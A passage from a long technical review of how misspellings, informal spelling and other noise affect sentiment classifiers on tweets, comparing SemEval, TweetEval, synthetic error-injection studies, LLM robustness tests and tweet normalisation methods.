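TeamX's results show how much the label mix can matter. The team ranked first on tweets but only 26th on text messages, where it scored almost 15 points lower than on the 2013 tweets. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute these uneven results to a weighting scheme that the team had tuned to the proportions of positive, negative and neutral tweets. Text messages were not necessarily much harder to classify than tweets, since NRC-Canada lost less than half a point between the same two test sets.

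All four systems lost between 12 and 23 points on the sarcastic tweets, though the scores are imprecise because there are only 86 of them. These tweets are hard because their writers mean the opposite of what they write. The organisers had no reason to expect worse spelling in them than in other tweets.

### RoBERTa before and after reading tweets

If unfamiliar spelling and slang were a large obstacle, a model pretrained on millions of tweets should do much better than one that was not. *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), a set of seven tweet classification tasks, tested this with three versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT developed by Facebook. The first was the standard model, pretrained on 160 gigabytes of general text. The second was the standard model with further pretraining on 60 million tweets. The third was trained from scratch on those tweets alone.

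They then trained each version on the same 45,389 labelled SemEval tweets and tested it on 11,906 others. Each score is the average recall over the three labels, as in the contest from 2017 onwards, and is the mean of three runs.

| Model | Average recall | Standard deviation over the runs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, general text only | 71.3 | 1.1 |
| RoBERTa, general text and then tweets | 72.6 | 0.4 |
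| RoBERTa, tweets only | 69.1 | 1.2 |
| SVM with words and character strings | 62.9 | not given |
| Bi-LSTM | 58.3 | not given |

Training on sixty million tweets raised the score by 1.3 points, barely more than the variation between runs. The model trained only on tweets did worse than the one trained mostly on ordinary text, possibly because the tweets came to just 3.6 gigabytes.

Barbieri and colleagues also compared the standard RoBERTa tokenizer with one built from tweets. The standard one split the sentiment tweets into 26.7 pieces on average and the Twitter one into 26.2, a difference they calculated as 1.4%. RoBERTa's general training text included 38 gigabytes from Reddit, so it contained plenty of informal English.

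This is the cleanest comparison in the section, because the test tweets, their labels and the training examples stay the same. It shows that a good general model has little to gain from further exposure to Twitter once it has seen 45,000 labelled tweets. It leaves open how much the model learned from those tweets about spelling and slang, as opposed to SemEval's topics and definition of neutral. It also cannot show how many tweets all three versions misclassify because of problems that no amount of exposure would fix, such as a one-off typo in the only opinion word.

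### Prompted models and fine-tuned classifiers

In the BOSS experiments, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, given only an instruction and no training reviews, scored 68.3% on the tweets on which the Amazon-trained T5 scored 49.9%. On Amazon reviews, T5 did better, scoring 90.9% to GPT-3.5's 85.6%. GPT-3.5 therefore lost 17 points between reviews and tweets, while T5 lost 41. Both models classified the same tweets, misspellings included, so most of T5's extra loss probably came from what it had learned from Amazon's star ratings.

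Adding examples to the prompt did not improve GPT-3.5's results on tweets. It scored 65.3% when the examples were Amazon reviews and 66.8% when they were tweets. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA got only 37.6% with no examples, so size or training mattered. Yuan and colleagues caution that the test tweets, with or without labels, may have been in the large models' pretraining data, which would inflate their scores.

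Fine-tuning on tweets is a fairer rival to prompting than fine-tuning on reviews. RoBERTa's 71.3 in *TweetEval* looks close to GPT-3.5's 68.3%, but the two scores use different measures and different test tweets, so they do not show which is better. Recent comparisons that use the same texts for both approaches mostly favour fine-tuning, though few of them are about sentiment in tweets:

- *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) compared both approaches on Turkish texts with three sentiment labels. Fine-tuned versions of BERTurk, a Turkish BERT, beat the prompted models.
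- *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) sorted tweets by members of the US Congress according to how they frame an issue, not by sentiment. Fine-tuned BERT models reached weighted F1 scores above 0.80, well ahead of a language model that the team asked directly.
- *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier study of 13 sentiment tasks on 26 datasets. Large prompted models did adequately on simple classification and fell behind small fine-tuned models on more complex tasks. They were clearly better when only a few labelled examples were available. The survey also cites a marketing study in which prompted models sometimes beat the older methods.

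*A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), which bears on the neutral label, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a RoBERTa classifier pretrained on 124 million tweets. On tweets about science, the two agreed strongly when the prompt defined each sentiment category, and the paper gives examples of disagreement when it did not. Both models could still be wrong where they agree. But defining the categories doesn't change the spelling in the tweets, so misspellings alone can't have caused the disagreements that the definitions removed.

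GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are several generations old and much less capable than current models. Their scores on tweets are better read as a lower bound for prompted models than as an estimate of how current ones would perform.

### What else could lower the scores

Five differences between reviews and tweets compete with errors as explanations for the lost accuracy: topic, length, the neutral label, label noise and date.

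Some evidence suggests that text length affects the scores. The BOSS team reports average lengths of 229 words for IMDb reviews, 132 for Yelp reviews, 55 for Amazon reviews and 20 for SemEval tweets. All five of Kaushik's classifiers scored highest on IMDb, then Yelp, then Amazon, then tweets, which is also the order from longest to shortest. (His Amazon reviews came from fewer categories, so their average length may differ.) A short text gives a classifier fewer other clues when it misses an opinion word, either because the word is misspelled or because people don't use it about films. The order is only suggestive, because training on IMDb also explains why the classifiers scored highest there.

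Changes of topic and date can sharply lower scores even within Twitter. On *TweetEval*'s hate speech detection task, RoBERTa scored 76.5 on the tweets set aside for tuning and 46.6 on the test tweets, although both sets came from the same platform and were written in the same style. Barbieri's team attribute the 30-point gap to differences in period and topic between the two sets. The sentiment tweets showed no such gap (71.4 and 71.3), perhaps because they come from several years of contests. Rosenthal's team noticed a smaller drop in 2014, when the best scores were lower on new tweets than on those from 2013. They suspected that teams had tuned their systems to the older test set, or that sentiment lexicons from 2013 had already become somewhat outdated.

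Label noise is harder to assess, but a rough calculation helps. Suppose that BERT would get 90.2% of tweets right, as it did with IMDb reviews, if every tweet had the correct label. If a share e of the labels were reversed, so that positive tweets counted as negative and vice versa, its measured accuracy would be

0.902 × (1 − e) + 0.098 × e

To bring this down to 79.3%, e would have to be about 13.6%. In the study by Mozetič and colleagues, two annotators gave opposite labels to only 3.4% of English tweets. The rate would be higher among non-neutral tweets, but 13.6% still seems far too high.

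A more serious possibility is that some tweets labeled positive or negative are really neutral. About nine in ten disagreements between annotators involved the neutral label. A classifier with only two labels can only guess on such tweets, so it would match the official label about half the time. If they made up 10% of the test set, BERT's accuracy would fall by 4 points, over a third of its total loss. They would have to make up 27% to account for the whole loss.

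The table shows which of these explanations each comparison can exclude.

| Comparison | Topic | Length | Neutral label | Label noise | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews to tweets (Kaushik and colleagues) | Partly, through Amazon and Yelp | No | Yes, with neutral tweets removed | No | No |
| Amazon reviews to tweets (Yuan and colleagues) | No | Partly, through SST | No, the definition changes | No | No |
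| Film reviews to tweets (Schmaltz) | No | No | Yes, with neutral tweets removed | No | No |
| Tweets to text messages (Nakov and colleagues) | No | Mostly, at about 25 words each | Partly, since the definition stays the same but the share changes | Mostly, since the labelling procedure stays the same | No |
| RoBERTa before and after reading tweets (Barbieri and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

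The RoBERTa comparison rules out all five because only the model's pretraining data changes. However, it measures familiarity with Twitter text in general, including hashtags, names and jokes as well as misspellings, so the 1.3-point gain does not estimate how much errors in the text reduce performance.

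## Experiments that add errors to clean text

Adding errors to clean text lets a tester measure their effect on a classifier separately from other changes. The tester takes a labeled sentence, such as "the plot was terrible", uses a program to add errors to a copy, keeps the same label and runs the classifier on both versions. The subject, writer and date stay the same, so any difference between the two predictions comes from the errors. Moving a classifier from reviews to tweets also changes the topic, the length and often the meaning of the labels, along with the spelling.

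The results vary enormously with which errors the tester inserts, how many and where.

### How programs insert errors

| Procedure | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard-neighbour replacement | Replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard | the plot was terrinle |
| Insertion | Adds a stray letter | the plot was terribnle |
| Deletion | Leaves out a letter | the plot was terrble |
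| Swap | Exchanges two neighbouring letters | the plot was terirble |
| Masking | Replaces a whole word with a blank marker | the plot was ___ |
| Grammar error | Changes a verb form, an article, a preposition and so on | the plot were terrible |

Masking a word simulates one that the classifier has never seen. Grammar errors usually come from correction corpora, collections of real writing, mostly by language learners, in which annotators have corrected the mistakes. A program can count how often writers put "in" for "on", for example, and insert that mistake into clean text at the same rate.

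Researchers state error rates in different units, which makes their results easy to misread. Some give the share of characters replaced and others the share of words. If a program replaces each character with probability p, a word of n letters contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Characters replaced | Three-letter words ("bad") | Five-letter words | Eight-letter words ("terrible") |
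|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 11.9% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 22.6% | 34% |
| 10% | 27% | 41.0% | 57% |
| 15% | 39% | 55.6% | 73% |
| 22.5% | 53% | 72.0% | 87% |

For five-letter words, "10% noise" can mean that one word in ten is damaged or about four in ten, depending on whether the rate applies to words or characters. Annotators change 7% to 12% of the words in English tweets. A program could damage the same share of five-letter words by replacing only 1.4% to 2.5% of the characters.

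### BERT on misspelled film reviews

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Kumar and colleagues replaced between 2.5% and 22.5% of the characters in IMDb reviews and SST-2 sentences with neighbouring keys, turning "human nature" into "human natuee", for example. They fine-tuned BERT at each error rate. Bagla, Kumar and colleagues used the same program, version of BERT and two benchmarks in a 2021 follow-up. The scores are F1.

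| Characters replaced | IMDb, 2020 | IMDb, 2021 | SST-2, 2020 | SST-2, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 | 0.938 | 0.89 | 0.918 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.914 | 0.80 | 0.880 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.882 | 0.70 | 0.847 |
| 15% | 0.51 | 0.843 | 0.60 | 0.804 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.810 | 0.54 | 0.790 |
| 22.5% | 0.41 | not tested | 0.49 | not tested |
| 25% | not tested | 0.758 | not tested | 0.746 |

Neither experiment strictly follows the paired design. Both teams inserted errors into the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test parts, so every score below the top row comes from a BERT model trained on text with errors. These scores therefore reflect both worse training and harder test sentences. The teams wanted to know what happens to companies that fine-tune on messy data, and their own product was a WhatsApp system for screening job applicants.

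The 2020 score of 0.41 on IMDb is worse than random guessing. IMDb has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so guessing would give an accuracy and an F1 of 0.5. If 0.41 were an accuracy, BERT would have got 59% of 25,000 reviews wrong, which is too many to be bad luck. An F1 of 0.41 is easier to get. A classifier that ignores the text and answers "positive" 35% of the time has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.35 for the positive label, which gives that F1. Most likely, BERT learned nothing useful from the damaged training reviews and favoured one label.

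The errors alone should not have made the 2020 sentiment score so low. Even with 22.5% of characters replaced, about 28% of five-letter words are intact, so a review of average length (229 words) would still contain about 60 undamaged words. The follow-up, with nearly the same damage, scored far higher. The two papers agree on sentence similarity, the third task they share. With 10% of characters replaced, BERT scored 0.65 in 2020 and 0.62 in 2021. The program that inserted the errors therefore probably worked the same way both times, and the fault was probably in the 2020 sentiment training. Bagla's team do not comment on the gap. The 2020 sentiment figures probably overstate the effect of typos on BERT several times over.

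The follow-up's 2021 scores also no longer show the puzzling result that BERT loses more on long reviews than on single sentences. BERT lost less on the long reviews at every error rate up to 15%. With 10% of the characters replaced, it lost 5.6 points on IMDb (long reviews) and 7.1 on SST-2 (single sentences).

Bagla's team also tested three models related to BERT. They describe RoBERTa as the most stable in most cases, which is true on IMDb at every error rate. On SST-2, BERT overtook it once the program replaced 20% of the characters.

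### Why older topic classifiers barely moved

The word-count classifiers that Agarwal and colleagues tested in 2007 sorted articles by topic almost as well with errors in 40% of the words as without them. BERT, a much newer model, looks far more fragile, partly because the errors in its tests were counted by character rather than by word. Damaging 40% of the words is about the same as replacing 10% of the characters, and at that rate BERT lost 6 to 7 points in the more believable of its two tests.

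Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the redundancy of long articles. If an article has ten words that point to its topic and each has a 40% chance of damage, the chance of losing all ten is about 0.01%. A sentence like "the plot was terrible" has only one opinion word, which is damaged 40% of the time. Word-count classifiers also ignore a damaged word, while BERT still processes its subword pieces.

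In *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016) measured how ignoring words affects the accuracy of sentiment classification. They trained a small neural network that reads short runs of words on clean text, then replaced a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in its test texts with a blank marker to imitate the unknown words in Twitter posts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

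| Words blanked out | Film review sentences | Stanford film review sentences | Customer reviews of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.5 | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| 10% | 79.4 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| 20% | 77.9 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
| 30% | 76.5 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Blanking out nearly a third of the words lowered scores by four to six points. The blanks gave the network no information, so misspelling the same words in ways it merely failed to recognise would have done about the same damage.

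In the same paper, Li and colleagues tested the effect of a change of subject. When they trained the network on film reviews and tested it on the customer reviews, with no errors added, it scored 67.5%, which is 15.7 points lower than after training on customer reviews. That drop is about three times the loss from blanking out 30% of the words. Both sets are reviews with the same two labels, so going from films to products is a much smaller change than going from films to tweets.

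### Grammar errors from real corrections

Typos are the easiest errors to program, but people writing in a second language also make many grammatical mistakes. Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, took their errors from a corpus of corrected student essays at the National University of Singapore, which includes the sentence "Will the child blame the parents after he growing up?" They picked eight common types of error, including wrong articles, prepositions, verb forms and word choices, and recorded how often each occurs.

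They then fine-tuned models on clean text and inserted the errors into the SST-2 sentences that each model had classified correctly. In one version, a program inserted errors at random places in proportion to their frequency in the essays. In the other, a search program tried many errors and kept those that did most to change the model's answer. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong.

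| Model | Accuracy on clean SST-2 | Random errors, 14% of words changed | Worst-case errors, quick search, 8% of words changed | Worst-case errors, thorough search, 8% of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 90.4% | 4.6% | 37.6% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 92.1% | 4.7% | 33.5% | 58.5% |
| RoBERTa | 94.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% | 56.4% |

The random errors would lower BERT's accuracy by at most 4.4 points (4.7% of 92.1%), and by less if some of its wrong answers became right. This loss is modest considering that the program changed more than twice as many words as the students got wrong (about 6%).

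The search program did seven to twelve times as much harm to BERT with about half as many changes. Real writers do not search for the errors that will confuse a classifier, so the worst-case columns describe a deliberate attack. But the results show that the position of an error matters far more than its presence. Kumar's team cite a 2020 study by Sun and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about typos in the most informative words. This matters for tweets because people often respell and stretch the words that carry the opinion, and random insertion does not reproduce that habit.

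*Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) models a wider range of errors, using correction corpora in English, Czech, German and Russian. Its program, KaziText, estimates from a corpus how often writers make eight kinds of mistake, among them wrong capitals, misspellings, missing punctuation, split words and wrong word order. It can imitate a particular group of writers and scale the number of errors up or down. Error rates vary widely between groups. Annotators corrected 4.7% of the words in essays by native English-speaking students, about 11.6% in two sets of writing by English learners, and 15.6% in Czech web discussions.

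Across several tasks, the models' scores fell roughly in a straight line as the share of altered words rose to 30%. The lines looked much alike for different groups of writers, even though the groups make quite different mixtures of errors, so Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of error matters far more than the type. They describe fine-tuning BERT on SST-2 and three other GLUE tasks for the same test, but the results they discuss are for grammatical analysis, finding names, translation and reading comprehension. The straight-line pattern is therefore an assumption for sentiment, though the 2021 BERT scores on SST-2 follow it fairly closely.

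The rule about amount has exceptions. Putting whole texts in lower case reduced name-recognition scores by more than 30 points in two of the three languages tested. Sentiment classifiers rely much less on capitals, and the BERT model that Kumar's team used discards them anyway. *Lexical Features Are More Vulnerable, Syntactic Features Have More Predictive Power* (Novikova, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers that use measurements of vocabulary and sentence structure, with IMDb among the datasets. Artificial alterations changed the vocabulary measurements more, but the smaller changes in the sentence-structure measurements affected classification more. For such classifiers, errors that disrupt sentence structure may do more harm than expected from their number.

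### Large language models

Sentiment results for prompted models are scarce. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 1,000 sentences from SST-2, in clean and damaged versions, and 872 Chinese reviews. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, while the few-shot prompt also included some solved examples.

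| Data | Condition | Clean | With errors | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Zero-shot | 92.8% | 86.0% | 6.8 |
| SST-2 | Few-shot | 95.8% | 91.9% | 3.9 |
| Chinese reviews | Zero-shot | 85.2% | 84.8% | 0.4 |
| Chinese reviews | Few-shot | 88.9% | 88.1% | 0.8 |

The drops in this table are differences between the scores. The zero-shot drop on SST-2 is 5.2 in the paper's own table but 6.8 in its text, and the few-shot drop is 3.9 in the table but 3.8 in the text.

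GPT-3.5's drop of 6.8 points looks large for a model of its size, but some of it probably comes from sentences that no longer expressed the original opinion. The program that added the English errors dropped words, added spurious ones, replaced words with common ones or changed verb forms, apparently up to four times per sentence, but did not misspell words. If it made two changes per sentence on average and half of them removed a word, a given word would disappear from roughly one sentence in 19, since SST sentences have about 19 words. If the missing word is the only one that expresses an opinion, no reader could recover the label.

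The Chinese errors replaced 5% of the characters with ones that sound or look similar, without changing the sentence structure. They had almost no effect, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of insertions and deletions.

Newer experiments cover more models but test tasks other than sentiment classification. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built MulTypo, a program that generates typos in 12 languages, and tested 18 open models with typos in 10%, 40% and 70% of the words. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, arithmetic problems, translation and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Inference is the closest of these to sentiment classification, because the model picks one of a few labels, and typos affected it least. Alibaba's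 Qwen models scored almost the same with typos in 10% of the words as on clean text. On arithmetic, their accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% when 70% of the words had typos.

In some model families, larger models lost less accuracy to typos. With typos in 10% of the words, Google's smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score, the middle one 5.7% and the largest 3.7%. The Qwen models showed no such trend (5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%). Adding examples to the prompt raised scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and misspelled text. Examples did narrow the gap in Zhang's experiment on SST-2, but the errors and the task were different, so both findings can be right.

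Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, measured how often typos change the answers of small models that return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The inputs came from two inference tests and a set of invented hospital notes, which the models had to sort by urgency. Typos in 20% of the longer content words changed 16.0% of the answers from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 8.0% from one with 4 billion and 6.0% from one with 9 billion.

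The smallest model changed 28% of its answers on the harder inference test but at most 3% on the hospital notes. Delaunay explains that a note usually contains several signs of an emergency, so the added errors leave some intact, as they would some opinion words in a long review.

Ryu and colleagues asked language models whether a text supports a stereotype about one of two people. The models had three possible answers, similar to the choice between positive, negative and neutral. The table shows how many answers changed with the error programs set to 0.3, which the researchers treat as closest to real user text.

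| Model | Typos | Informal spelling | Lost punctuation and capitals | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (12 billion parameters, 2026) | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion, 2025) | 4.0% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion, 2024) | 10.7% | 10.6% | 4.3% | 12.3% |

The newest models change their answers least, and size isn't the only reason, since the two 8-billion-parameter models differ in how often they change theirs. GPT-5.4 changes its answers at about the same rate for every type of error. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because the team could get repeatable answers only from the models it ran locally.

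Models also flipped from "neither person" to one of the two far more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. If sentiment classifiers behaved the same way, they would label misspelled neutral tweets as positive or negative. A lexicon classifier would instead drift towards neutral as it failed to recognize misspelled opinion words. None of these studies tested the direction of sentiment flips, though it would matter a lot to anyone who uses classifiers to estimate how opinion divides.

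### Training on text with errors

The obvious remedy is to train the classifier on text that contains errors. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2018 study by Heigold and colleagues in which this reduced the damage to neural models. On SST-2, Tao's team found that training on random character errors helped a 7-billion-parameter model but hurt a smaller one until most words contained errors.

Kumar's and Bagla's teams also trained BERT on text with errors, although neither presents this as a remedy. The training text had exactly the same kind and amount of error as the test text. In the 2021 version, BERT still lost 3.8 points on SST-2 when the program replaced 5% of the characters. This loss is what one would expect if the errors removed the evidence for some sentences' labels.

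Náplava and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of two methods: training a model on text with errors, and using a separate grammar corrector to fix the text before the model reads it. Both methods beat a model trained on clean text once the share of words with errors passed a threshold, which was 5% or lower. Both slightly reduced accuracy on clean text. In a test on grammatical analysis, training on errors worked best when the error rate in the training text matched the rate in the test text, so someone preparing a classifier for tweets would need to know how many errors tweets contain.

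They also tested both remedies on 2,223 sentences that Czech users had typed into a translation website. People had corrected each sentence by hand, so the team could translate the original and corrected versions. They scored the translations with BLEU.

| Translation system | Sentences as typed | Sentences corrected by people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on inserted errors | 47.0 | 50.5 |
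| Clean training, with an automatic corrector in front | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Training on inserted errors recovered about half of the 7.6 points lost to users' real errors, so training on synthetic errors can help with natural ones. That result is for translation, however, where systems train on enormous amounts of text. The automatic corrector did better on two tasks with less training data, and Náplava's team recommend correction for such tasks. Fine-tuning BERT on a few thousand labelled tweets is probably closer to those tasks than to translation.

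Li and colleagues tried to make a network more robust without adding errors to its training text. During training, they penalised it whenever a small change in its internal numbers would have greatly changed its output. With 30% of the words blanked out, this raised accuracy on the Stanford sentences from 77.8% to at most 78.8%. It helped more when the network was trained on film reviews and tested on customer reviews, raising accuracy from 67.5% to as much as 72.0%.

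These experiments do not show that training a review classifier on text with errors prepares it for tweets. The BOSS training method that randomly altered words in the reviews did not improve accuracy on tweets. That accuracy also depends on what SemEval's annotators meant by "neutral".

### How realistic the inserted errors are

Most of these experiments insert many more errors than tweets contain. At 7% to 12% of words, real tweets correspond to the lightest settings. The relevant results for short sentences are these:

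- Kumar's BERT lost 3 points of F1 on SST-2 with 2.5% of the characters replaced, which damages about 12% of five-letter words.
- Bagla's BERT lost 3.8 points with 5% replaced, or about 23% of such words.
- Yin's BERT lost at most 4.4 points of accuracy with grammar errors in 14% of the words.
- Li's network lost 1.8 points on the Stanford sentences with 10% of the words blanked out.

Together, these experiments suggest that errors at the rate found in tweets lower the score of a model from BERT's generation by two to four points. BERT lost 10.9 points when it moved from IMDb reviews to tweets, so errors could explain about a fifth to just over a third of that loss. This is a rough estimate, because the experiments use different scores and two of them trained BERT on the errors it was tested on.

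Experiments that add errors to clean text could overestimate how much accuracy classifiers lose on real user-generated text, because people repeat many non-standard spellings so often that language models learn them. Most of the words that annotators rewrote in tweets were deliberate forms like "pls" and "soooo", which a typo program almost never produces. The experiments could also underestimate the loss, because opinion words attract unusual spellings and some writers make many more errors than others.

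Whether errors are random or human-like matters less for classification than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues designed MulTypo to imitate typists. It puts errors more often in long words and in the later letters of a word, and it swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. English-speaking raters judged 10 out of 15 of its damaged sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 from a program that ignores the keyboard. The team then compared both programs with real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, using one Gemma model and four languages and scoring out of 100.

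| Task | Share of words with errors | Random typos | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 10% | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| Inference | 40% | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| Inference | 70% | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |
| Arithmetic | 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Arithmetic | 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Arithmetic | 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

On inference, the three sources of error did about the same damage at 10% and 40%. On arithmetic, random typos did much more harm than human ones. Zhao's team say the effect of their own MulTypo typos generally falls between the other two, but the model scored highest on MulTypo's text in 12 of the 15 comparisons, so its typos are easier for the model than real errors, as well as more natural-looking. MulTypo never changes numbers, which may explain part of its advantage on arithmetic. The Wikipedia set also includes edits that replaced a word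 with one of a different meaning, which are harder for the model than typing slips.

Formatting errors generally do less harm than misspellings. Removing punctuation and capitals caused fewer flips than typos for three of Ryu's four models and the same number for the fourth, GPT-5.4. In Delaunay's tests, removing them changed accuracy by at most 4 points, while typos in 20% of the words lowered it by 3 to 11. No experiment in this section inserted emoji or hashtags, which would be difficult in a sentiment test because an added smiley changes the opinion. Ryu's informal-spelling program adds "lol" to the ends of sentences, which is harmless in a test about stereotypes but could turn a complaint into a joke in a sentiment test.

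The whole design depends on the assumption that the damaged copy deserves the same label as the original. A single slip to a neighbouring key can turn "fun" into "gun", "good" into "food" or "not" into "hot". With 10% of the characters replaced, "not" contains an error 27% of the time, and a reader who can't tell whether the word was there can't tell whether the text is a complaint or a compliment. Delaunay protected words like "not" and "never" from typos for this reason. Yin's program replaced some words with dictionary synonyms, which may match a different sense of the word, and Zhang's program deleted words.

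Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether each damaged text still supported its original label. A simple check would be to have several people label the damaged sentences and see how often they agree with the original labels. If the classifier's score dropped more than people's did, the extra drop would be the classifier's own failure, and the rest would come from information that the added errors had destroyed. At the follow-up's highest setting, where about three-quarters of five-letter words contain an error, BERT still scored about 0.75 on both benchmarks, and careful human readers might not do much better.

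## Experiments that correct or strip real tweets

An experimenter can take a real tweet that people have already labelled, correct its spelling and run the classifier on both versions. As in the experiments on clean text, the topic and label stay the same. This design comes closest to measuring how much spelling errors reduce accuracy on Twitter, because the errors are real and appear where the writers made them.

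The main weakness of these experiments is the correction step. A careful person can remove the errors and change little else, but a program misses some errors and adds new ones. The score after automatic correction therefore reflects both the accuracy recovered from fixed words and the accuracy lost to the program's mistakes. If researchers also retrain the classifier on the corrected text, they are comparing two classifiers as well as two versions of the text.

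### Translating tweets into standard English

Van Hee, Van de Kauter and colleagues (2017), in *Noise or music?*, treated non-standard English as a foreign language and used translation software to turn it into standard English. Their example is "Its so keeeewl, lol", which the program corrects in three steps:

1. It separates the words and shortens stretched ones, giving "Its so kewl , lol".
2. It translates whole words and common abbreviations, giving "Its so cool , laughing out loud".
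3. It translates short strings of letters, which lets it repair words it has never seen and separate merged ones. "Its" becomes "It is".

To check the program, two linguists corrected 100 SemEval tweets by hand. They changed 206 of the 2,185 words (9.4%), which is in the usual range for English tweets. The program made 40% of those corrections, and 86% of its changes were right. In those 100 tweets, it fixed about 82 words, changed about 13 wrongly, and left more than 120 non-standard words unfixed. One of its mistakes turned "#Illini" into "#I willini". The team rejected another version that fixed about as many words but made over 50 wrong changes per hundred tweets.

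Van Hee's team then trained a support vector machine on 11,338 SemEval tweets, once as written and once after normalisation. Its features included words, strings of letters, sentiment lexicons and counts of capitals and repeated punctuation. A search program chose the best features and settings separately for each version. The table gives F1 averaged over all three labels, including neutral, which the SemEval score leaves out.

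| Test | Messages | As written | Normalised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation on the training tweets | 11,338 | 75.29 | 74.17 | −1.12 |
| All new messages | 8,987 | 68.23 | 68.90 | +0.67 |
| 2013 tweets | 3,813 | 66.89 | 68.26 | +1.37 |
| 2014 tweets | 1,853 | 65.73 | 67.37 | +1.64 |
| Sarcastic tweets | 86 | 46.38 | 50.42 | +4.04 |
| LiveJournal blog sentences | 1,142 | 68.63 | 69.67 | +1.04 |
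| Text messages | 2,093 | 71.57 | 70.31 | −1.26 |

(Cross-validation trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, in turn. Another table in the paper gives 64.73 for the 2014 tweets as written, which would make that gain 2.64.)

Normalisation lowered the score in cross-validation but raised it on new messages. The result on new messages is the better guide, because the search program had picked the settings that scored best in cross-validation. However, it picked quite different settings for the two classifiers. The one for raw tweets could draw a curved boundary between the labels and was penalised heavily for each training mistake, a combination that tends to fit the training data too closely. The one for normalised tweets drew a straight boundary. Part of the gain on new messages may therefore come from the settings rather than the cleaner text.

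The paper reports the overall gain as significant (p < 0.001), but its test overstates the significance. The team drew 5,000 random resamples of the test messages and compared the two sets of 5,000 scores. The p-value from such a test shrinks as one draws more resamples, so almost any difference would look significant. The gain in accuracy was 0.68 points, or about 61 messages. If exactly one of the two classifiers was right on a tenth of the messages, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

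Normalisation worsened results on text messages, which are noisier than tweets. The normalisation program did about as well on them as on tweets, fixing 39% of the non-standard words in a small sample, so a lot of noise remained. The classifier trained on raw tweets was probably better prepared for that noise. The program also introduced errors. It changed "But i noe she not free on wed" to "But i noe not free on wed", dropping "she" and leaving "noe" uncorrected.

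The gains on tweets may be small because the errors were mostly in words that carry no opinion. Normalisation raised the sentiment lexicons' coverage by only 0.22%. Van Hee and colleagues found that writers respelled grammatical words, as in "wiv u" for "with you", far more often than they respelled opinion words. SemEval's lexicon filter may have contributed to this pattern, and normalisation might help more on tweets collected without the filter.

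### Matching words by sound

Satapathy, Guerreiro and colleagues report a larger gain in *Phonetic-Based Microtext Normalization for Twitter Sentiment Analysis*. They picked about 4,000 tweets at random, and three people labelled each one positive or negative. Their program first uses a list of 1,727 acronyms and 512 emoticons to turn "ulkgr8" into "you look great" and ":)" into "smiling". It then handles unknown words with Soundex, an old method for matching names that sound alike. Soundex keeps a word's first letter and replaces the consonants after it with digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. Both "coooooooool" and "cool" become C400.

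The team ran a ready-made classifier, based on the sentiment lexicon SenticNet, on the original and normalised tweets. Accuracy rose from 77.47% on the original tweets to 81.59% on the normalised ones, or about 165 more tweets classified correctly. Because the team did not retrain the classifier, this comparison isolates the effect of normalisation better than Van Hee's.

The paper reports only the combined effect of the emoticons, acronyms and respelled words, so the 4.1 points don't measure the effect of misspellings alone. Emoticons are not misspellings, and turning ":)" into "smiling" gives a lexicon classifier a word it can look up. A classifier built on a word list also stands to benefit most from correction.

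The Soundex step can also add sentiment that a tweet doesn't express. It matches unknown words only against SenticNet, and many words share a code. For example, "luv" has the same code as "love", "leave" and "life". The classifier judged "hey m8 . whr we goin 2n8" negative before normalisation and positive afterwards, though the tweet is just a question about evening plans.

### Corrections that lower the score

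Elahi and colleagues tried six ways of cleaning their Bangla comments. They corrected 1,000 of the comments by hand and measured how closely each method's output matched the corrections. They also asked four native speakers to rate the output, mainly on whether it kept the meaning.

| Method | Overlap with the hand-corrected text (BLEU) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
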